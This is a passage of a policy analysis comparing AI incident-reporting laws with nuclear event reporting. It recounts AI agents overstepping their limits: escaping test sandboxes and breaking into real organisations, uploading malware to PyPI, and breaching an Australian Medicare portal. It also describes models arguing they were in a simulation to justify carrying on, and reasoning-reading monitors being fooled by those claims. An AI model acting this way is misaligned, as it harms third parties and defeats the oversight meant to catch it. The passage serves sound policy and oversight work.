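It is also unclear whether OpenAI filed a critical safety incident report with California's Office of Emergency Services. The state's Attorney General separately used an investigative subpoena, served in October, to obtain information from the company, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A coalition of 15 states had demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency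 From OpenAI*, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of the whole industry.

These inquiries show that governments can obtain information without a reporting duty, but only if they know that something has happened. Hugging Face noticed the July attack and disclosed it. If the agents had entered the systems of a company with weaker monitoring, the states might not have known to ask. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies still decide for themselves how, when and what to report after such escapes.

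### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how safely it did so. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in an environment with exploitable flaws.

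On its first page, the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code provision on public nuisance, but not SB 53, the state's AI reporting law. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of another statute could in principle support a claim under it. But IBTimes UK's summary says the complaint's claim under this law concerns misleading safety statements and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and does not mention a missed incident report.

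These older laws suit the state's case better than SB 53 would. To show that OpenAI broke its reporting duty, Bonta would need to prove that one of the four conditions applied, and the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. A claim about misleading statements can rest on the difference between what OpenAI told the public and what it did. For the nuisance claim, IBTimes UK reports, the state argues that the harm from unsafe testing to companies, public bodies and people online could outweigh its value to society. That argument does not require a hospital or power grid to have failed already.

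OpenAI itself reported the more than 80 losses of control, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK. Bonta's statement that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents" might suggest 80 similar attacks, but the phrase "loss of control" could cover anything from an agent that briefly ignored an instruction to one that broke into another company. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The state disagrees and points to an intrusion into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

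Outsiders cannot tell who is right without a description of each case. An incident report could supply these descriptions, which Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding. In the complaint, he says the company answered his subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents only in general terms. He says OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about.

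OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the Attorney General's office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can brief investigators many times and still leave out details they want. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The Anthropic incidents give this reply some support, but they are not evidence against the separate allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own safeguards.

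The state wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI develops and tests its models, and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. These penalties would be small for a company of OpenAI's size unless the court counted a very large number of violations, so an order to change its practices would probably matter more.

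Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the lawsuit could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and testimony from the other. Myrow cautions that this depends on the case reaching trial without a settlement.

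## When does the deadline start if no alarm has sounded?

OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face. If so, California's 15-day deadline could not have started before then, even if the attack had met one of the state's four conditions. Most reporting deadlines start when the company discovers an event, so how soon a government hears of it depends on how closely the company monitors its own systems as well as on the length of the deadline.

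### Whose knowledge counts at a nuclear plant

The 60 days for an LER always run from discovery. The telephone deadlines in eCFR's *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* run from discovery only if the event was already over when staff noticed it. The NRC treats emergencies that nobody declared at the time similarly. If staff later realise that plant conditions had met the criteria for an emergency, they can comply by calling within an hour of that discovery.

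Under the guidelines, if a technician sees a problem on Monday and an engineer does not review it until Friday, the 60 days for the LER start on Monday. Otherwise, a plant could postpone its deadline by delaying the review.

Some problems take time to recognise. An error in an old design calculation, for example, might make no difference or might mean that a pump would fail in an accident. The NRC allows plant staff to evaluate such a problem before they decide whether to report it, and sets no fixed number of days for the evaluation. The more the problem matters for safety, the faster the evaluation should be. Staff must act, and report if necessary, once they can no longer reasonably expect the equipment to work or once significant doubts arise. They cannot wait for proof that it would have failed.

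The same guidance applies when a plant reviews its old design documents and finds a discrepancy. A developer searching records of past AI tests is doing something similar.

### What an AI developer must know

California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. This could mean the day an employee sees what an agent did, or the later day when the company concludes that the event met one of the four conditions. The second reading could delay a report by months if the company had to work out whether a model had deceived it. The first is closer to the NRC's approach and fits the purpose of a deadline better, but a developer could argue that it hasn't discovered a critical safety incident until it knows that the event was one.

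New York and Illinois will leave less room for this argument. Their 72-hour deadlines will start when a company learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it cannot gain time by declining to draw that conclusion. Facts in a log that nobody has opened will not start the deadline, because the company has not yet learned them.

The deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice start when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. A well-founded suspicion should be enough to start them, because signatories must report suspected causal links as well as established ones. Article 55 of the AI Act does not specify a starting point.

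California's reporting form would not help officials check when a developer's deadline began. It covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, but not when or how the developer found out. A nuclear plant, by contrast, must explain in its LER how staff discovered each failure or procedural error.

### Old events

The nuclear rules also limit how far back the duty to report goes. Under eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system*, a plant must report an event that occurred within three years of its discovery, regardless of what the reactor was doing at the time or how minor the component that started it was. The same limit applies under the telephone rule and under eCFR's *§ 53.1640 Licensee event report system*, which covers plants licensed under the new Part 53.

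If an engineer reading maintenance records in July 2026 finds that both emergency pumps were out of action for a week in August 2024, the plant has 60 days from the discovery to file an LER, even if the pumps have worked ever since. If the failure had happened in May 2023, the plant would not have to report it under this rule, which covers only events from the three years before discovery. That cutoff does not apply to a breach of a safety limit, because a separate regulation requires plants to report those.

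California's reporting section does not limit how old a reportable incident may be. Read literally, it requires a developer to report any incident it discovers, however old, which would be stricter than the nuclear rule. But the law took effect on 1 January 2026, and a developer could argue that it does not cover an incident from 2025 that staff found later. The same doubt will arise in New York and Illinois over incidents from before 2027. The EU Code does not resolve the question for Europe either, because it sets deadlines for reporting but no age limit for incidents.

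### Events that exist only in logs

Operators notice most nuclear events fairly soon. A pump stops, a pressure reading moves and an alarm sounds in a control room that is always staffed. Standby equipment can fail without triggering an alarm, so the technical specifications require regular tests of it. These alarms and tests catch many ordinary faults, although they did not reveal the cavity at Davis-Besse for years.

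An AI agent can break into another company's computers without setting off a comparable alarm. The developer's software saves a transcript of what the model wrote, the commands it ran and the results. If nobody reads the transcript and the victim does not notice the intrusion, no person knows about it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes several such cases. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 past test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found that six runs, across three incidents, had led to unauthorised access to real organisations. The earliest incident was in April.

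All six runs were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the test environments.

In four of the runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took passwords and other credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python programs. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped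 once it concluded the company was real.

In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 had also noted in its reasoning that it was attacking a real system, so the transcripts explicitly recorded the problem long before anyone at Anthropic read them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

The first search was also incomplete. In a later assessment, Anthropic says it relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while preparing material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

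Anthropic's view of the incidents also changed. In July, it considered them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. If a reporting rule had depended on why a model acted, Anthropic could have argued that it discovered the event in July but didn't discover that it was reportable until months later. A rule based on what the model did, such as entering a real company's systems, would avoid this problem.

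### The Medicare portal

According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), an experimental OpenAI model broke into an Australian government portal while OpenAI was training and evaluating it on research questions to be answered from public statistics. One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model got into non-public parts of the statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says the model did not reach any individual patient's records.

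Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The breach took place between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.

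At most 54 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's internal record, and at least another 29 days between the record and the email. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and that investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

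Uncertainty about what a model did is a reason to send a short notice early and correct it afterwards, as nuclear operators do. OpenAI might say in its defence that it needed time to establish what had happened. The same review found activity on three other Australian government websites, and in one case it was unclear whether the information should have been accessible. OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach also changed. In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but IT-Online, relaying the company's later statement, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

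### The dates under each rule

The table shows when each deadline would have expired if the events had been reportable and the rule had been in force. The deadlines run from 24 July, when Anthropic identified its first three incidents, and from 12 August, the latest date on which OpenAI could have discovered the Medicare breach.

| Rule | Anthropic's three incidents | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
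| NRC telephone call, 8 hours | 24 or 25 July | 12 or 13 August |
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | 27 July | 15 August |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach, 5 days | 29 July | 17 August |
| California, 15 days | 8 August | 27 August |
| NRC written report, 60 days | 22 September | 11 October |
| What the company did | Notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July; published on 30 July | Emailed Services Australia on 10 September |

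OpenAI's email would have missed every deadline except the one for a nuclear plant's written report. Even if sent on time, it would not have counted as a report under the AI laws, because those reports go to officials in the EU or in the developer's state, and OpenAI sent the email to the foreign agency whose computers the agent entered.

Anthropic acted much faster, though it is unclear when its deadline started. On 23 July, its reviewers found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and the company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. Under the NRC's guidance, the clock might have started then, as it does when a technician sees a problem. New York's 72 hours would then have expired on 26 July, the day before Anthropic sent its notices. It is also unclear whether the clock would have started if an employee of Irregular had seen the transcripts first, because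 the laws refer to what the developer discovers or learns.

These deadlines would not have shortened the period before discovery, which was the longer one in both cases. Anthropic contacted the organisations three days after it found the incidents, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for between 85 and 114 days, depending on when in April it happened. The January incident went unnoticed for at least six months. Even an eight-hour deadline would have shortened only the 29 days that OpenAI took after its own discovery, not the 54 days before it.

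### The incentive not to look

Under a discovery rule, a careless developer can comply more easily than a careful one. Anthropic found three incidents within about a day of starting its review. If it had never done the review, it would have had nothing to report, no victims to notify and no bad publicity, and it would not have missed any deadline.

Nothing suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI deliberately avoided looking, but both began their reviews only when prompted by public news of the Hugging Face incident. Between them, the reviews uncovered at least five further breaches. Developers have other reasons to search, such as avoiding the embarrassment of a victim exposing a breach first. But Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so a developer may judge that risk small.

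Starting the deadline at the event would probably make matters worse. OpenAI would have missed a 15-day deadline by 4 July, over a month before it internally recorded the Medicare breach. An employee who found an old breach would have a strong reason to keep quiet, because the discovery would prove that the company had broken the law. Starting the deadline at discovery is fairer, but developers would also need a separate duty to look for incidents.

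#### Mandatory monitoring

A law could require developers to monitor their agents' activity as it happens. Anthropic accepts that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal its incidents sooner. Signatories to the EU's Code must check news reports and other outside sources, but these are little use when nobody outside the developer has noticed the incident.

People could not read all the transcripts themselves. The first stage of Anthropic's wider scan, which looked for signs of internet access, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. At one minute each, reviewing them would take one person more than 75 working years, so Anthropic used Claude for the second stage. But AI monitors can be fooled. When Anthropic tested some newer monitors on the old transcripts, those that read a model's reasoning after the fact missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's repeated claims that it was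 in a simulation persuaded them too. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught such behaviour reliably.

Legislators would also have to decide whether a flag from a monitor counts as discovery. If it does, a developer might make millions of discoveries in a single scan, nearly all of them harmless. If it does not, the developer could leave the flagged transcripts unread and its deadline would never start. One solution would be to give staff a fixed time, such as three days, to review flags above a certain level of seriousness. The reporting deadline would start at the end of that time, whether or not staff had reviewed the flags.

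#### Scheduled tests

Nuclear plants' regular tests of standby equipment offer another model. The NRC normally lets a plant assume that a fault found in a test began when it was found, but only if the test was on time. If the test was late, staff must assume that the fault began when the test was due, unless they have firm evidence of another date. If the equipment was then out of service for longer than the specifications allow, the plant must report it. A plant that puts off a test therefore risks having more to report.

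The NRC uses this assumption to date the fault, but the 60-day reporting period still runs from discovery. An AI law could use it to date discovery too. Suppose the law required developers to search the transcripts of every run within 30 days, and treated them as having discovered by then anything that a timely search would have found. OpenAI would have had until 19 July to search the Medicare run, and a 15-day reporting deadline would have expired on 3 August. OpenAI would have been late even if it had contacted the authorities on 12 August.

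This works best if the test has a clear result. Staff can check whether a supposedly isolated computer can reach the internet, and Anthropic says that careful checks like this could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. These checks would have been less useful against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. They also wouldn't have helped with the Medicare breach if the agent was meant to have internet access for its research. In that case, the developer would have had to search the transcripts for misconduct, and two competent reviewers might disagree about what they found. Anthropic initially searched only cybersecurity tests, which would have missed an agent looking up the cost of skin medicines.

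#### What a developer should have known

A court or regulator could instead hold a developer responsible for an event that a reasonably careful company would have discovered. The law would then not have to specify a monitoring method that might soon be out of date. The NRC uses similar reasoning when it warns that a plant cannot escape its duty by never "finding" information to be significant, although that warning concerns information the plant already has.

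Its weakness is that nobody yet knows what a reasonably careful AI developer does. In June 2026, OpenAI could plausibly have said that few people expected a model given a statistics question to break into a government portal. That claim would have been much less plausible after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic completed its first search quickly, which suggests that searching was practicable. However, Anthropic made a serious effort and still missed the fourth incident. A regulator that punished such a miss would discourage the next company from searching. It would be more sensible to penalise developers for failing to search, and to treat an incident that an honest search missed as discovered on the day someone finds it.

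Any of these duties would also have to specify how long developers must keep their transcripts. Anthropic says it generally stores the records of its benchmark evaluations, and it has run cybersecurity evaluations only since February 2025, so a three-year look-back in July 2026 would have covered all of those evaluations. A developer that deleted its records after 30 days could not have found an incident from April when it searched in July.

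## What happens after a report is filed, or is not filed?

A developer can report a critical safety incident to California in a few sentences. A nuclear plant that files an LER has to explain what failed and why, what other equipment could have done the same job, and what it will change. The difference affects how much officials and other companies can learn from a report.

### What a report must contain

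The NRC requires a narrative of the event that a reader who knows commercial nuclear plants, but not this particular plant, can fully understand. The operator must describe the state of the plant before the event, the approximate time of each occurrence, and the cause of each equipment failure or human error, if known. It must give the manufacturer and model number of each failed component, describe its corrective actions, refer to similar earlier events at the plant, and name a knowledgeable employee the NRC can telephone. If an event was unusually complex or significant, the NRC can demand more information in writing.

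The operator must also assess what the event meant for safety, including which other equipment could have replaced whatever failed. A broken pump matters less if a backup was ready. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) records that the agency had also wanted to ask which systems could have helped if another had failed. Operators objected that they could imagine endless combinations of failures. The NRC settled for extra information about events during shutdowns, when its analysts cannot assume that the usual equipment is available.

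The EU's Code of Practice requires less engineering detail than nuclear event reports do, but asks for much of the same information. The European Commission published a template for the EU reports on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). California requires much less information than the Code does.

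| | Nuclear plant's LER | EU Code of Practice | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Detailed narrative with dates and times | Dates and chain of events | Date and a "short and plain statement" |
| Cause | Cause of each failure or error, if known | Root cause analysis in the final report | Not required |
| Consequences | Effect on safety, including which backups were available | Harm caused, and to whom | Only what is needed to show that the incident qualifies |
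| Corrective action | Required | Required | Not required |
| Related events | Similar earlier events at the plant | Connected patterns, including near misses | Not required |

California also asks whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, but does not have to. The EU's Code requires providers to send updates until they have resolved the incident.

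Suppose Anthropic had been required to report that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of programs. In California, it could have given only the date, the reason the incident qualified and a sentence about the upload. In a report like an LER, it would also have had to explain why the model had internet access when Anthropic believed it had none, and say whether similar incidents had happened before.

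### Who reads a nuclear report

The NRC publishes the telephone notifications in daily bulletins. Its *Event Notification Reports for 2025* (2025) lists a bulletin for every working day of October that year. The bulletins also cover hospitals and companies that use radioactive material. Retracted notifications stay on the record. The *Event Notification Report for December 18, 2025* (2025) reprints an October notification from the Arkansas health department under a banner stating that the event "has been retracted".

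The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* notes that LERs are public too. Before the 2000 amendments, some operators argued that reports of invalid actions, such as a broken relay starting a generator, would give the public an exaggerated sense of trouble. The NRC replied that plants had been reporting such events since 1983, that it knew of no undue alarm, and that the operators had given no examples.

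Officials still have to recognise which events are important. In its fiscal 2025 report to Congress, the NRC admitted that its staff did not recognise until July 2025 that a hospital event from fiscal 2023 might belong in such a report. It blamed an oversight by staff and promised to review its database more often. No event at a commercial nuclear plant met the criteria for the fiscal 2025 report.

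### How close a plant came to core damage

NRC analysts also check every LER for signs that a plant came close to a serious accident. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that they first screen the reports against qualitative criteria. For the events that remain, they estimate the probability of core damage, usually with a computer model of the plant.

The model starts with a disturbance, such as the loss of outside electricity. It branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. A path that ends in core damage is called an accident sequence. Multiplying the probabilities along the path gives the probability of that sequence, and adding the probabilities of all such sequences gives the probability of core damage.

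If a disturbance has occurred, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, the chance of core damage given that the event happened. The NRC therefore sets the frequency of the event to 1. The calculation treats equipment that failed as failed, but still gives equipment that worked its usual chance of failing. As a result, an event can have a high conditional core damage probability even if every backup worked.

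If equipment was out of service but no disturbance occurred, analysts calculate how much the fault added to the risk:

increase in core damage probability = (core damage rate with the fault − normal rate) × time the fault lasted

For example, if a broken generator raised the rate by 8 in a million per year and stayed broken for three months, the probability would increase by 2 in a million. The NRC calls such a fault a precursor if the increase is at least 1 in a million (10^-6). It calls the precursor "important" if the increase is at least 10^-4 and "significant" if it is at least 10^-3, and it includes significant precursors in its reports to Congress.

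For actual disturbances, the threshold for a precursor is either a 1 in a million probability of core damage or the plant's own probability of core damage after it permanently loses its normal feedwater and condenser, whichever is higher. The NRC uses this threshold to keep uncomplicated shutdowns out of the count. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, lists a loss of outside power at the South Texas plant as a precursor with a probability of 4 in a million. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana had a probability of 6 in a million but was not a precursor, because Waterford's threshold is 18 in a million.

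#### The storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020, a windstorm damaged all six sources of outside power at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators powered its safety equipment for about 25 hours. Debris clogged a strainer in the water system that cooled one of the generators, but operators bypassed the strainer and the generator kept running. The plant declared an unusual event, the lowest class of emergency. NRC inspectors found no violations that were more than minor.

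Hunter (2021), in *Final ASP Analysis*, nevertheless put the conditional core damage probability at 8 × 10^-4, or about 1 in 1,250. The most likely accident sequence accounted for about 35 percent of that probability. In it, both generators would have failed, then two cooling systems that can work without them, and operators would have been unable to restore power within 30 minutes. The risk was high because the plant had only two such generators and no second reactor on site to draw power from.

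The estimate depends on several judgements. Hunter assumed operators had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to bypass a clogged strainer. The plant had portable pumps and generators for emergencies, but the NRC had little data on their reliability, so Hunter assumed they would fail at three times the rate of permanent equipment. Without the portable equipment, the probability would have been about ten times higher, enough to make the storm a significant precursor. Because Hunter states these assumptions, another analyst can change one and see how much it affects the result.

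The NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* describes the storm as a comparatively high-risk event even though the emergency systems kept working. To decide whether similar plants needed prompt changes, NRC analysts made a separate calculation using the normal frequency of weather-related power losses. The NRC discussed both analyses with the industry in a public webinar and sent the lessons to other plants in an information notice, *IN 2021-03* (2021).

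### Why AI incidents have no comparable score

Nobody can calculate a similar probability for the Hugging Face attack. An analyst would first have to choose an outcome to measure. Reactor analysts use core damage, a physical condition that engineers can define. AI analysts could use the state laws' threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but very different chains of events could cause that much harm. AI researchers have not agreed on what would have to happen between agents escaping a sandbox and a disaster of that size, or on which defences would have to fail.

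Frontier AI also lacks estimates of how likely failures are. Nuclear analysts can estimate how often a diesel generator fails to start because plants have started them many times, and some of the data comes from the reports themselves. When operators asked the NRC to stop collecting reports of most invalid starts, it refused because each one is an unplanned trial of the equipment. Its analysts compare these trials with planned tests to see whether they can combine the results. The industry's voluntary database did not separate out invalid starts, so it could not replace the reports.

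AI developers have no comparable record of how often, for example, an agent that escapes a sandbox goes on to attack someone. Even if they had one, the rate might not hold for the next model, which could be in use within months.

Failures can also be linked. For Duane Arnold, Hunter assumed that about 13 percent of strainer blockages would affect both strainers at once. The agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, so one agent's decision to attack probably made others more likely to join. There is no data to estimate how much more likely.

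The nuclear figures are also partly guesswork. Hunter assumed a 10 percent chance that operators would fail to connect a fire pump, only because NRC guidance treats that figure as suitably cautious for most such actions. But engineers accept the overall structure of the model, and they can test how much this guess affects the result. An AI analyst would have to guess at the structure too, and could easily leave out the most important sequence of events. The calculation might still help researchers find gaps in their knowledge, but a regulator should not use the resulting number to decide which incidents to ignore.

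The lack of a reliable score also makes the state laws' deception condition harder to apply, because a developer must judge whether catastrophic risk has increased to know whether to report. For nuclear events, the NRC's analysts usually calculate the probability after the report. Hunter completed the Duane Arnold analysis nearly seven months after the storm.

### Who sees an AI report

California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public. The Office or the Attorney General may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The same rules apply to reports from employees protected by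 the state's whistleblower law.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist or a competing developer cannot use it to obtain them. From 1 January 2027, the Office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, using only anonymised and aggregated information. The annual report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

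Only a few companies train frontier models, so it may be hard to anonymise a report without removing most of its useful content. If only one developer reported an unusual incident in a year, a detailed description could identify the company. Disclosing only that the state had received one report would protect the company but would not help anyone prevent a similar incident. If the incident happened just after the previous annual report, other developers could also wait almost a year to learn even that.

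There are good reasons for some secrecy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their test environment, and an early public report could have shown criminals how to exploit it. This reason weakens once the software's maker fixes the flaw, but California's exemption has no time limit.

The European Commission said its incident-reporting template would promote "consistent and transparent reporting", according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). However, the AI Act does not require the Commission to publish completed forms, and Article 78 requires it to protect confidential information such as trade secrets.

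The AI Office can do more with a report than California's Office of Emergency Services can. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents from the provider, evaluate the model, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A short first report can lead to a detailed investigation. In California, the Attorney General can use subpoenas, as he did with OpenAI, but the reporting section does not give the Office of Emergency Services a power like the NRC's to demand more information.

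### Penalties for not reporting

The NRC judges a missing report largely by how much its absence interferes with the agency's work. In 2000 it planned to treat a failure to telephone as a level III violation, on a scale from I (the most serious) to IV, if the failure substantially affected the agency's response. A missing licensee event report (LER) would be level IV. Some operators thought level III too harsh, because most of these calls concern matters of little significance. The agency answered that level III would be appropriate only in some cases, but that it would not normally reduce the level if a late call delayed a necessary inspection.

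The EU's maximum fine is much larger than the states'. Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, if it breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum would be 600 million euros. The Commission can also fine providers for giving it incorrect or misleading information.

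California's SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. New York's amended law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's penalty applies only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones have the same duty to report. California might be able to sue a smaller developer under its Unfair Competition Law, but the penalties under that law are only thousands of dollars per violation.

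A $1 million penalty alone gives a large developer little reason to report a serious incident, because the developer could easily afford it and might lose far more if the public learned of the incident. The prospect of a public lawsuit, or of having to explain later why it stayed silent, may be a stronger reason.

Filing a report in the EU is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. But the facts in the report could lead to an investigation, so a company that fears it has broken another part of the Act may be reluctant to file.

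Penalties also deter companies only if the government can find out about unreported events. The NRC has inspectors who work at the plants. Hunter lists ten precursors for 2024, and one of them, a generator failure at Waterford, was identified through an inspection finding and had no LER. None of the AI laws provides for government inspectors stationed at a developer, so officials depend mainly on the company, its employees and its victims to tell them about events. Even if officials learn of an event, they may have to prove that it met a vague definition before they can penalise the company for not reporting it.

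### What nuclear reports cost and what they yield

The NRC has deliberately reduced the number of reports that nuclear plants file. In 2000 it estimated that complying with the two reporting rules took about 700 hours a year per reactor, roughly a third of one full-time job. It expected its amendments to save 132 of those hours, after plants had spent about 200 hours adapting to the changes.

The NRC stopped requiring a report whenever a plant was outside its design basis, the conditions and requirements it was designed to meet. That rule had produced reports of design errors with little or no effect on safety. Operators still had to report significant design errors under other rules. The NRC also proposed requiring a report on any badly degraded component whose fault might affect similar components. Operators objected that they would have to screen every component failure, and the agency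 narrowed the requirement to cases in which one cause could disable equipment in different systems.

The NRC also changed which safety systems' activations had to be reported. Until then, plants had to report the activation of any "engineered safety feature", as defined in each plant's own safety analysis report. Several plants did not include their emergency diesel generators, which are very important, while most included less important systems such as fuel building ventilation. Most operators who commented wanted to keep relying on their own documents, but the NRC chose a common list so that it would receive consistent reports about the most important equipment. AI regulators could run into the same problem if they relied on each developer's own safety framework to decide which events were reportable.

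The NRC also extended the deadline for LERs from 30 to 60 days. Engineers sometimes needed more than 30 days to find a root cause, and the plant then had to file an amended report. With more time, plants could submit more complete reports and amend fewer of them. The agency stressed that plants should not take longer to fix the problem.

The NRC set the telephone deadlines according to how soon it might need to act. The four-hour deadline was for events that might lead it to activate part of its emergency response plan within that time, and the eight-hour deadline was for events that might call for a special inspection within about a day. The agency had first proposed eight hours for nearly all non-emergency calls, but North Carolina objected. The state's radiation officials, who advise its leaders during an incident, said it could be hard to get prompt information from a plant unless the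 NRC's rules required it. The agency kept the four-hour deadline for events that involve a news release or a notice to another government body.

One commenter warned that the rules could make plants less safe, because maintenance staff might disable a safety system to avoid reporting an accidental start. The NRC kept the requirement but let plants report most invalid starts by telephone within 60 days, and said the lighter burden would reduce any temptation to disable systems.

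According to Hunter, plants submitted 165 LERs in 2024, more than the year before but still close to the historical low. That is fewer than two per reactor, based on the 95 reactors operating in 2025 according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. NRC analysts screened out 141 of the reports, studied the other 24 events in more detail, and found that nine were precursors.

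Most reports describe events that posed little danger, but analysts can find patterns by reading them together. Over the three years to 2024, the NRC identified 16 precursors involving failures of emergency diesel generators, matching the highest three-year total in the programme's history. The ten-year trend is not statistically significant, so the high total may be due to chance, but a plant that knew only of its own broken generator could not have noticed it.

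The NRC identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. One of the two was the storm at Duane Arnold. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of their value.

The industry wants to cut the telephone reports further. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, petitioned the NRC in 2018 to remove the non-emergency calls, according to Sieracki's *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants*. In 2021 the Commission told its staff to work on a change, but not to shift the job of gathering and checking the information from the plants to NRC inspectors. In June 2024, Furstenau (2024), then the agency's acting executive director, asked the Commission in a paper of the same title to approve a proposal to eliminate some of the non-emergency triggers.

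## What could count as a reportable AI event when no limit has been exceeded?

The nuclear industry is trying to shorten its list of reporting triggers. AI legislators have not yet written a list for events that hurt nobody, but they could adapt several of the nuclear triggers, most of which do not depend on a numerical limit.

| Possible AI trigger | Nuclear counterpart | Evidence needed | How it could fail | Ready to become law? |
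|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action outside the authorised scope | Operation that the technical specifications prohibit | The agent's instructions and permissions, and a log of its actions | Vague instructions leave the scope unclear | Yes, for actions that affect outsiders |
| Failed or bypassed safeguard | Seriously degraded barrier | A record of what the safeguard should have stopped and what got past it | Some safeguards fail every day | Yes, for isolation and stored model weights |
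| Loss of monitoring | Major loss of emergency assessment capability | Disabled alerts or gaps in the logs | A company that monitors little has little to lose | Yes, if an agent caused the loss |
| Behaviour or capability missing from the published risk assessment | Unanalyzed condition | The assessment and a record of the behaviour | A vague assessment seems to cover everything | No |
| One flaw that defeats several safeguards | One cause disabling several redundant sets of equipment | A root cause analysis | Nobody has established which safeguards are independent | Only to decide which events need a full report |
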